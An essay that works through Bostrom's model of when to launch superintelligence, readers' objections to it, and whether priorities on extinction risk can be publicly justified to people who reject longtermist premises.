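Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette, which nobody has to play. Bostrom instead compares it to heart surgery for a patient who might die on the operating table but will die of the disease without an operation. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only up to a point.

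### The 97% limit

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people alive today would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes new medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

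Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, so it lengthens expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 2.9%, so a launch raises life expectancy if x, the chance that it kills everyone, is below about 97%. With a 90% chance of killing everyone, a launch would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

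The limit is much lower if superintelligence adds fewer years to people's lives. If success gives people 60 years instead of 40, the condition is (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x must be below about 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to about 67%.

### Waiting for a safer launch

A developer can also delay the launch to do more safety research. Suppose the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch.

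If the risk starts at 20%, waiting one year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them had an 80% chance of benefiting from an immediate launch, so these deaths lower the average person's chance of benefiting by about 2 points. The two effects nearly cancel out, and the best wait is 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 5%, a year of research adds half a point to the average chance of benefiting and deaths subtract about 2.4, so it's best to launch at once. If the risk starts at 50%, research adds 5 points and deaths subtract about 1.2, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

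More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year (r = 0.105), waiting for it to fall below 18.6% (p) shortens expected life, even though launching superintelligence at that level of risk means 1.5 billion expected deaths.

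Both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 50% and research cuts it by 1% a year, the best wait is zero, because waiting lowers the risk so little. The best wait is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%.

Bostrom then changes his assumption about how people value their extra years. The table shows his results when research cuts the risk by 10% a year. The waits come from his tables, and the limits in the second column follow from his formulas.

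| Version of the model | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait from a 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also making life after launch twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also giving extra years diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

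Discounting future years favours waiting here because it reduces the gain from success. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice as much as life today, instead of 35 times as much.

A better life after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and research cutting the risk by a tenth each year, even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify launching at a risk above 34%, because waiting would improve people's chances of reaching that future.

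**Diminishing value** means that ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He takes the strength of this effect from health economics studies. Including it somewhat lengthens the best wait before building superintelligence.

### A pause after the capability exists

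In the model so far, safety research is equally productive at all times. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have the real system to study, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, once the capability exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

In one scenario, the capability is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year until then. The risk is 11.8% when the system first exists, and the best pause is 3.6 months, which lowers it to 8.2%. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

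Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumes research slows down at those points. Nobody has measured these rates of research progress, so the case for a short pause depends heavily on his guesses about them.

In Bostrom's model, it would often be better to build the system sooner if developers could, because the productive period of research would start earlier. He calls the general approach of building quickly and then pausing before launch "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the five-year scenario with a 20% risk, the best plan is to get the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. This brings the launch forward by four years but raises the risk from 8.2% to 10.5%, which adds about 180 million expected deaths.

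He also adds safety tests. In this version, at first nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers run a new test whenever they have cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk, so a system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

Even such weak tests are useful. In the five-year scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the developer launches early after good results. Bostrom counts both changes as improvements because both raise the expected benefit to people now alive. A company could therefore run honest tests, respond to them sensibly by this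 measure, and still expose everyone to more risk than if it had not tested.

### The old, the sick and the young

Averaging over everyone now alive hides a conflict of interest about when to launch superintelligence. People likely to die soon lose more by waiting, so the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

The formula for p shows how large the difference can be. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, an 80-year-old with eight years left does best if the launch happens as soon as the risk is below 54%, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left does best if it happens once the risk is below 13%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best launch date is today for the 80-year-old and nearly 13 years away for the 20-year-old.

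The real gap is probably wider, because the formula spreads each person's chance of dying evenly over time. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. Until that person starts to age, waiting barely lowers their chance of survival.

People with a poor quality of life also have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He finds that the shorter life expectancy in poor countries outweighs any reason their younger populations might have to wait.

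The view that life beyond about 70 adds little, because the person has already had a full one, would instead make the best delays significantly longer. Bostrom thinks this view appeals to people mostly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AI might cure. Even today, he notes, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

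The conflict could also affect who makes the decision. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch, so it might never happen.

### Extinction has no extra weight

In this kind of model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as a 20% chance that half of humanity dies, provided that the survivors are otherwise unaffected. In both cases, each person has a 10% chance of dying and an expected 1,260 years of life (0.9 × 1,400), and expected deaths are 820 million. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. W is therefore just 8.2 billion.

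A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that its simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves about 246 million people who could have descendants.

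Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat a lottery that kills some people differently from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers match. That's a reasonable defence of the paper, but both points come from outside the model, in which the two deals are equal.

The model has no category for lasting subjugation either. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of launching a *misaligned* superintelligence, one with goals that conflict with ours, could plausibly be as high as 100% on his assumptions, since it might not kill everyone. Another commenter objected that people could end up in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If such a life also lasted 1,400 years and was as bad as an ordinary life is good, launching would be worthwhile only if success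 were about three percentage points more likely than servitude. This condition hardly matters when success is likely, but near the 97% limit, where success has a 3% chance, even a very small risk of servitude would be enough to make launching not worthwhile.

### Objections and replies

Several readers complained that the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, but said that his fuller models would not recommend launching immediately in every ordinary case even if people lived for a billion years. Discounting supports his claim, because at a 3% rate an endless life is worth 33.3 years and a life of 1,400 years is worth 32.6.

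A much smaller gain in lifespan would change the results far more. If success leaves people with 60 years to live instead of 1,400, the best delay when the starting risk is 20% rises from eight months to nearly 11 years. At a 3% discount rate, the same change lowers the highest risk worth taking in a now-or-never choice from 44% to 15%. The case for haste therefore depends on superintelligence defeating ageing, rather than just improving medicine.

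It also depends on most people getting the treatment. A commenter imagined a case where only the world's billionaires, about 3,000 people, would live for 1,400 years, which would raise average life expectancy by about four hours. If 1% of people got the treatment, the now-or-never limit would still be 25%, but the other 99% would be risking their lives without benefiting.

Another reader pointed out that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence, and objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, though he models safety research in great detail. Bostrom answered that progress on longevity has been slow so far, but gave no estimate. He accepts that defeating ageing this way would justify longer waits. In the five-year scenario with a 20% risk, if death rates fall to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause rises from 3.6 months to 1.3 years, or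 3.2 years with a lower discount rate.

Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 0.76% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 deaths a day), less than a third of the 2.5% the model assumes. People have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period. With 0.76% in the formula, the best wait starting from a 20% risk is about 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is probably a little shorter than 11 years, but eight months looks much too short.

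**Consent.** A developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, while a surgical patient risks their own and can refuse the operation. Jan Kulveit objected in a comment that the surgery analogy leaves no room for the patient's preferences, as if a utilitarian planner would decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options. He also expects that whoever decides about superintelligence probably won't use the most legitimate process, and he thinks this makes it useful to know how the decision would affect different people's interests.

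The reply is a good reason to do the analysis, but it doesn't establish that anyone has the right to act on the result. A launch that raises average life expectancy could still lower it for many young people without their consent.

**Children and the future of humanity.** Kulveit also objected that, besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. These are wishes of people now alive, so someone who counts only present people could still take them into account.

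Bostrom thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want superintelligence launched later for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want it launched earlier for hers. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had put off.

That wish could justify a much longer wait. One commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6%. Remaining life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Another reader doubted that most people care this much, citing falling birth rates and the finding by Schubert and colleagues that few people see extinction as uniquely bad. But the survey answers behind that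 finding changed sharply with the wording, so they are weak evidence about what people would sacrifice.

Oliver Habryka raised the same worry by applying the model to earlier generations. If people in the year 1500 could have taken a gamble with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone, they would have gained on average by taking it. The model would give no weight to the billions of people who have lived since.

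Bostrom said he would not argue that the present-people view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one possible component of a more complex view, like a faction in a "moral parliament". He writes in his paper that the analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as development moving to less careful countries or a temporary ban becoming permanent.

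Kulveit predicted that people would quote the work as a general argument for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, introduces the paper by quoting its abstract, which opens with the comparison to surgery. The abstract also mentions the person-affecting stance, but a reader could easily remember the comparison and forget that the argument depends on that stance.

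### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones studied a similar trade-off with income as the main benefit. As Bostrom summarises it, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The danger therefore builds up for as long as the AI runs, whereas in Bostrom's model it comes all at once and waiting reduces it.

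How long a planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. In a simple version of the model, AI raises incomes by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life today is worth six times a year's income. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. This would make people 55 times richer, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the last, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4.4%.

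In the second case, no amount of money could make life more than a sixth better, so getting rich would never justify more than a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. Jones likewise found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Forecasts of medical progress can therefore matter more than forecasts of growth.

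### Short waits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The wait he proposes is close in length to the 3.6-month pause in many of Bostrom's results, but it could recur with each big advance, while Bostrom's pause happens once, before full deployment.

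If only people now alive count, a single 90-day wait of this kind is easy to justify when the risk of extinction is substantial. About 15 million people die in 90 days. If the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a relative 10% a year, 90 days of research averts about 42 million expected deaths. At a 1% risk it averts only about 2 million, fewer than die during the wait. But if research at that stage cuts the risk at Bostrom's faster rate of 70% a year, 90 days averts 21 million expected deaths even at a 1% risk.

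These figures are based on the assumption that an earlier launch would have saved everyone who dies during the wait, which makes waiting look as harmful as possible. Amodei's proposal might do much less harm, since a rule about using a model to build its successor need not stop doctors from using the current model.

### Acceptable risk as a choice of values

Someone who cares only about people now alive has good reason to spend heavily on safety measures that don't delay AI. But if only waiting would reduce the risk of extinction further, they may accept a level of risk that a longtermist would find appalling.

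Concern for humanity's survival also favours launching superintelligence eventually. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) treats the benefit of superintelligence as protection against other existential threats, such as bioweapons and nuclear war. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors should accept even more risk. For example, suppose other threats carry a 0.2% chance of extinction each year and a successful launch would end those threats. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should then launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1.9%.

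The table compares this with the other cases, starting from a 20% risk that research cuts by a tenth each year.

| What the decision-maker expects or cares about | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Present people's years of life, with 1,400 years if the launch succeeds | 18.6% | 8 months |
| The same, with 60 years if it succeeds | 6.4% | 11 years |
| 1,400 years, but giving up a tenth of life expectancy for future generations | 6.3% | 11 years |
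| Only humanity's survival, with other threats at 0.2% a year | 1.9% | 22 years |

The first two rows differ in their medical forecast, which evidence could in principle settle. The first and third differ only in how much people now alive would give up for those who come later, and no safety test can measure that.

A strict limit on extinction risk needs a moral defence just as much as a loose one does. A regulator who set the limit at 18.6% would accept nearly a one-in-five chance that humanity ends, but lowering it to 1.9% would mean waiting 22 years. About 1.4 billion people would die in that time at today's rate, including many whom a successful launch might have saved.

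## Whether the priority can be justified to people who reject its premises

A regulator who limits extinction risk, whether to 18.6% or 1.9%, acts on behalf of billions of people, many of whom disagree about what the living owe future generations. Even if the regulator is right, those people may deserve reasons they can accept. Political philosophers call this requirement *public justification*.

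John Rawls, the American philosopher who did most to develop the idea of public justification, started from the fact that political power is always coercive. A company that breaks an AI safety law faces penalties even if its owners think the law is mistaken, and everyone else bears the risks the law allows and has to wait for the products it delays. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a coercive law is publicly justified if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient if it favours the law and nothing defeats it.

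Most theorists apply this test to what people would accept if they had better information and reasoned well, because testing people's current opinions would let one stubborn or misinformed person block any law. But a philosopher who idealizes people too much may end up imagining a public that agrees with the philosopher. Even so, a poll can't settle whether a rule passes, especially on extinction, where a few extra sentences changed many people's answers.

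### Shared reasons and separate reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether people must all have the same reason to accept a priority for it to be justified to them. The *consensus* view requires a shared reason, while the *convergence* view requires only that each person have a reason of their own, as when two people trade apples for bananas because each wants some of the other's fruit.

Suppose three people support a law that makes companies test whether their models could help someone build a pathogen. One doesn't want to die in a pandemic, another believes God forbids gambling with creation, and the third is thinking of Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. On the convergence view, all three reasons help justify the law. On the consensus view, only the first does, but it's enough because the other two people don't want to die in a pandemic either.

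*Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier, 2010) defends convergence, which is still a minority position according to *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*. Convergence lets longtermists use their own reasons to justify a law, but it also lets other people reject the law for reasons that longtermists don't share. It can therefore make a law easier or harder to justify.

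Rawls expected free people who reason carefully to keep disagreeing about basic values. He attributed this to the *burdens of judgment*, such as evidence that is hard to weigh and differences in life experience. Many philosophers dispute the details, but his account of reasonable disagreement is the most influential one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*.

People can reasonably disagree about population ethics, because every major view has consequences that its own supporters find uncomfortable. Neutrality about adding happy people leads to Broome's puzzles. The total view leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Willis and colleagues note that MacAskill thinks this conclusion isn't so hard to accept. Other philosophers know the same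 arguments and reject it, and a person can take either side without being selfish or confused.

An experiment could settle whether a pathogen spreads through the air, but not whether preventing human extinction should take priority over preventing a recoverable catastrophe. Political philosophers haven't helped much with this moral dispute, partly because they often take population size as given, as Meijers (2017) observes in *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers*.

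### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The best-known complaint that existential risk researchers rely on values most people don't share came from two people in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the field's most influential work follows a "techno-utopian approach", which they trace to total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism (the belief that exploring forms of life beyond the human, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds, has value).

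These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that humanity could live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress and still suffer an existential catastrophe under this definition. They doubt that many people would put that future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

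Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share the approach is suggestive but thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were male and the median age was in the early thirties. But the association's membership doesn't show who would agree with its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp accept that nobody knows how many people would. The finding that only about one in five people at first see extinction as uniquely bad supports their claim more directly.

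Cremer and Kemp also worry about what officials might do in the name of preventing extinction. Bostrom has described a surveillance system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and officers can send police or drones to stop a suspect. He proposes it for a world where some new invention would otherwise destroy civilisation, but Cremer and Kemp think a government could use the same reasoning with much less justification. They cite the precedent of nuclear weapons, which the United States used to justify far more secrecy and to give one person the power to launch an attack. In the book version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they add that the approach serves the interests of elites who are contributing to the risk.

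Cremer and Kemp propose four remedies. Researchers should study the likelihood of extinction separately from how bad it would be, state their moral and factual assumptions, and adopt better methods from fields such as climate science. Most importantly, the field should recruit people with more varied values and backgrounds, and put its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

One reply is that an unusual view can be correct. Cremer and Kemp concede this, and say only that relying on one such view is risky when so much is uncertain. Another reply is that small groups with unusual values often do work that is useful to others. Atheists can benefit from a hospital run by nuns, and people who care nothing for digital minds can benefit from pandemic research that a transhumanist paid for. This is a good defence of research and philanthropy, but it is weaker once the same small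 group helps to write binding rules, because people who reject the group's values cannot opt out of those rules the way an atheist can choose another hospital.

Defenders can also question the case for democracy. Cremer and Kemp cite work suggesting that democracies fight fewer wars, though some political scientists dispute this, and theoretical results in which diverse groups solve problems better than experts. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that such theoretical results hold only if the group's members are competent enough. They add that experts may not be much better than anyone else at predicting the far future, in which case a diverse group may be the best option.

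The first remedy is the easiest to adopt, but it only postpones the problem. Scientists don't need to take a position on population ethics to estimate how many people a pathogen would kill and whether the survivors would recover. But an official dividing a budget between extinction and recoverable disasters needs a value for W, the number of deaths considered as bad as extinction. Cremer and Kemp think most people would agree that extinction is bad. This does little to help the official choose W, because most people also agree that a disaster that kills 90% of humanity is bad.

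### RAND's attempt at neutrality

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, carried out under the 2022 Act that required such an assessment, is the closest thing to an official attempt at neutrality. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis and colleagues wanted an approach that people with different ethical views could all accept, and borrowed Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same arrangement from within different moral outlooks.

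Utilitarians may give priority to preventing even very unlikely disasters because there could be 80 trillion people still to come. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this amounts to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". He thought survival was one value among several, and that a generation may reasonably run some risks to protect other things that give life meaning.

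Willis and colleagues then turn to contractualists and to virtue ethicists, who start from what a person of good character would do. Both may give priority to likely harms that people already suffer, especially if the victims are vulnerable or belong to one's own community. Critics find such views parochial and complain that people who don't use expected value can't easily rank policies.

To accommodate all of these views, the RAND team describes each hazard by four kinds of consequence:

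- deaths
- damage to ecosystems
- disruption of economies and governments
- reduced human capability, which includes people's health, their relationships and their control over their surroundings

This improves on counting deaths. An AI takeover that killed almost nobody but left everyone powerless would score very low on the first measure and very high on the last. This approach also accounts for Nye's other values, which people can lose without dying.

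But the scales don't distinguish extinction from a disaster with many survivors. The highest category for deaths is "billions or more", and the longest duration is "centuries or more", so a war that killed 2 billion people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed everyone. Willis and colleagues do distinguish extinction from the collapse of civilisation in a diagram of possible outcomes. They have high confidence that humanity can't recover from extinction, but low confidence in current knowledge of how a collapse might lead to it. They don't say how much worse one would be than the other.

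The assessment also does not use probabilities as the main basis for comparing hazards, because the evidence is too sparse and too different from one hazard to the next. That choice is defensible, but suppose an official could fund only one of two safety programmes, one against extinction and the other against a disaster that would kill 90% of people. The official could not learn from the assessment which to fund.

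The assessment works as a shared description of the hazards, and people with any value of W could use it. But it leaves the hardest question about priorities unanswered, which may not be neutral in practice. Willis and colleagues suggest resilient communities with healthier environments as an example of a policy that people with different views support, but such communities would help most in disasters that leave survivors.

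### Four decisions

Requiring protection against mass death is the easiest decision to justify. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that work on existential risk may pass the test because the same disasters threaten people alive today. Almost everyone has a reason not to want to die in one, so a law requiring this protection can pass the test even on the consensus view. Libertarians, who object to most regulation, often allow the state to restrain one person who threatens another's safety.

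The cost of a safety rule still matters. If a rule cost Americans $10 billion in higher prices, each would pay about $30. If a life is valued at $7 million, $30 is a fair price for cutting a person's own risk of death by about 1 in 230,000. Someone who thinks AI could never kill large numbers of people would refuse to pay, but that disagreement is mainly about facts, and better evidence could change their mind.

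Spending more to prevent final disasters than recoverable ones is much harder to justify. Choosing Programme B, against extinction, over Programme A, against the disaster that kills 90% of people, raises the risk of death for everyone alive today by about 1 in 1,400. People who hold the total view can accept this for the sake of future lives, and so can people who value humanity's survival highly enough for its own sake. For someone who counts only present people, no benefit offsets the added risk.

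It doesn't follow that the government must choose A. Longtermists are members of the public too, and choosing A means giving up what they see as a better chance of saving almost everything that matters. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy seems to support this kind of objection. Even if people share a concern for the poor, a programme to help them may lack justification because a different one would reduce poverty more effectively. By that reasoning, each option is ruled out by the people who prefer the other, so the government may not fund either, even though both groups think that is the worst outcome.

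A more sensible approach is to compare each programme with doing nothing. Both are then acceptable, since each averts more than a million expected deaths among people now alive. Because there is no shared reason to prefer one, a fair vote can decide between them. An elected legislature could choose B, provided it explained the choice and the losers could campaign to reverse it. A company has no comparable authority, whether it gives extinction extra weight in its own unpublished severity ratings or decides to give it none.

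Programmes to prevent extinction and programmes to prevent recoverable catastrophe can both pass an ordinary American cost-benefit test, so often nobody needs to choose between them. Extra weight for extinction can also break ties between programmes that would save equally many present lives. Few people would have grounds to object to this, apart from those who think a disaster with suffering survivors would be worse than extinction.

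The case for funding refuges can't rest on present lives in the same way, because the lives saved would be worth only a small fraction of the cost. Shulman and Thornley instead base it on what present people would pay, giving the example of $5 a year per American.

An average willingness to pay of $5 could hide a lot of disagreement. If a quarter of Americans would pay $20 and everyone else nothing, the average is still $5, but an equal tax would make three-quarters of the population pay for something they don't value. This is acceptable in cost-benefit analysis, where one person's gain can offset another's loss, but it's a problem for public justification, which requires a reason for each person.

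Whether the objection succeeds depends on how widely the test applies. Rawls reserved it for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, so on his version an ordinary vote could probably settle a $5 charge. The philosopher Jonathan Quong applies it to laws in general. Gerald Gaus, another theorist of public reason, thinks laws should be justified separately unless they strongly affect one another, so a legislature couldn't justify refuges by adding them to a popular pandemic bill. Voluntary contributions would avoid the objection, but many people who want refuges might leave others to pay. The government would also have to choose who gets a place, and people might accept a lottery much more readily than a list of officials.

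**Delaying beneficial AI for small cuts in risk** is the hardest of the four to justify. Suppose a new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and another year of research would lower this to 0.9%. The delay would avert 8.2 million expected deaths. But about 62 million people die each year, so if the system could have saved more than 13% of them, the delay would cause more expected deaths than it averted. If the system could have saved all of them, only someone who set W above 62 billion, or 7.6 times the death toll of extinction, would favour waiting.

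Individuals would disagree about the delay even if they all cared only about themselves, because the old and the sick lose more by waiting than the young and healthy. If the starting risk were 20%, the same year of research would avert 164 million expected deaths, and far more people would have reason to accept the delay.

Some people who want to slow AI are not longtermists. Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for recommending research on safe advanced AI instead of delaying or stopping its development, and think transhumanist hopes may explain his preference. Citizens' assemblies might well be more cautious than the experts, as the public often is about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. People who doubt that AI will cure many diseases also lose little by waiting. A delay could therefore win broad support, but that support would depend on what people believed about AI's benefits, and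 patients who expected a cure could still reasonably object.

| Decision | Who could accept it, and why | Who could still reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring protection against mass death | Almost everyone, because they or people they care about could die | People who think the danger is imaginary or the cost too high |
| Spending more on final disasters | People who value future lives or humanity's survival; others if present lives don't suffer or a fair vote decides | People who count only present lives, if the choice costs lives |
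| Funding refuges | People willing to pay for humanity's survival; others as a cheap result of ordinary politics | People who must pay but don't value it, if every law has to pass the test |
| Delaying beneficial AI for small cuts in risk | People who give extinction a high weight, expect few benefits or can safely wait | People likely to die during the delay whom AI might save |

### Why counting only present lives isn't neutral

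Governments would still be making a contested moral choice if they counted only people now alive. Everyone agrees that those people matter, but not everyone agrees that future lives can be left out of the calculation. Leaving them out sets W at 8.2 billion, the death toll of extinction, and someone with the total view can reject that number as reasonably as others reject one a million times as large. Similarly, a government that ignored the deaths of foreigners would not be neutral between people who care about foreigners and people who don't.

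The best defence is that the government relies only on the part of morality that everyone shares, so it doesn't have to claim that future people are worthless. This defence works for deciding whether to do at least a certain amount. Longtermists and their critics can both accept that 7.38 million expected deaths justify Programme A, even if longtermists think other reasons matter far more.

Everyone agrees that the deaths of people alive today count, so officials can use them to justify a minimum level of protection without taking sides on what else matters. But officials can't use those deaths alone to set a maximum, or to rank extinction above recoverable catastrophe, without assuming that nothing else counts, which many people reject.

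Longtermists make their own version of this mistake when they argue that the stakes are too high to wait for agreement. Barrett and Schmidt discuss Ross Mittiga's proposal that governments may use normally illegitimate powers in a climate emergency, and consider whether it could extend to existential risk. They expect most theorists to reject the idea, and warn that a permanent state of emergency could itself lead to lasting tyranny.

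If billions of people now alive are in danger, nearly everyone can recognise an emergency. But if the emergency is large only because W is a million times the death toll, officials who use it to justify imposing that value on people who reject it are arguing in a circle. Longtermists could still argue that the government should do what is right even if it can't justify this to everyone, but then they are rejecting the requirement of public justification.

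### People without a vote

Future people can't vote, lobby or sue, and theorists of public justification have mostly not counted them as part of the public. Barrett and Schmidt describe a dispute about whether this is fair. Tyler John argues that whatever makes a state answerable to its citizens, such as coercion or domination, also applies to people born later. Ludvig Beckman replies that present governments don't rule over future people, who can repeal any law they dislike.

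Beckman's reply is much weaker when today's decisions are irreversible. People born under a permanent AI dictatorship couldn't repeal it and would have a strong complaint against whoever allowed it. If humanity goes extinct, nobody is born who could complain. An official who represented only the people who will actually exist would have strong reasons to oppose dictatorship and ruined farmland, but no constituents to protect from extinction. Giving that official constituents who might never exist would assume that their non-existence is a loss, which is one of the points in dispute.

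Giving future people votes in proportion to their numbers would be worse, because the living would lose every conflict, much as Nye feared. Barrett and Schmidt cite a relatively conservative estimate of 10¹⁴ expected future people, more than 10,000 for each person alive today. Some countries and regions have instead appointed ombudspeople for future generations, who can speak for people not yet born without outvoting the living.

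Foreigners also cannot vote in American elections, though they are alive now and could be consulted. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so about 96% of the lives that Programme A would be expected to save are in other countries. Most of the dead would also be foreigners if an American regulator approved a system that killed everyone. Theorists usually treat the public as the citizens of one state, which makes little sense for a risk to people in every country.

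In Bostrom's model, an earlier AI launch is better for people with fewer years left to live, so people in countries with short life expectancies could lose more from a cautious rule made in Brussels or California. But they would gain from an early launch only if the new medicine reached them, and people in poor countries have good reason to doubt that it would reach them quickly.

Agencies could partly remedy this by counting harm to people abroad when they assess AI risks. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. But agencies would still not be asking those people what risks they would accept. Cremer and Kemp suggest assemblies in which citizens from around the world discuss the futures they want. Such an assembly could consider the four decisions separately, with the deaths, delays and costs of each set out for people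 in different countries.
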